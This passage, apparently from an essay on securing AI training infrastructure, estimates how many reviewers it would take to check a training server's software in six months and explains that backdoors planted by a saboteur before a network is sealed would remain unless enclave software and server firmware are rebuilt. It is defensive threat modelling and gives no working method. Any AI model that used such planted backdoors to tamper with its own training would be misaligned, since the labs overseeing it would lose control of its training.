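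Six months is also a short time for checking software. Reading the 15 million lines that a training server might use would take about 50 person-years, so a company would need 100 reviewers to finish in six months. If it could cut the enclave's software to 3 million lines, an invented figure, 20 reviewers would be enough. In 2025, Thiergart called for a radically simpler training stack but described how to build one as an open problem.

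Sealing the network does not remove code that is already inside. A saboteur could plant a backdoor years before a company decides to switch to a sealed network, while its engineers are still installing packages under ordinary rules. To remove such code, the company would have to rebuild the software in its enclaves from checked source code and rewrite the firmware on every server. It could do much of this within six months only if it had already prepared and reviewed a smaller software stack.
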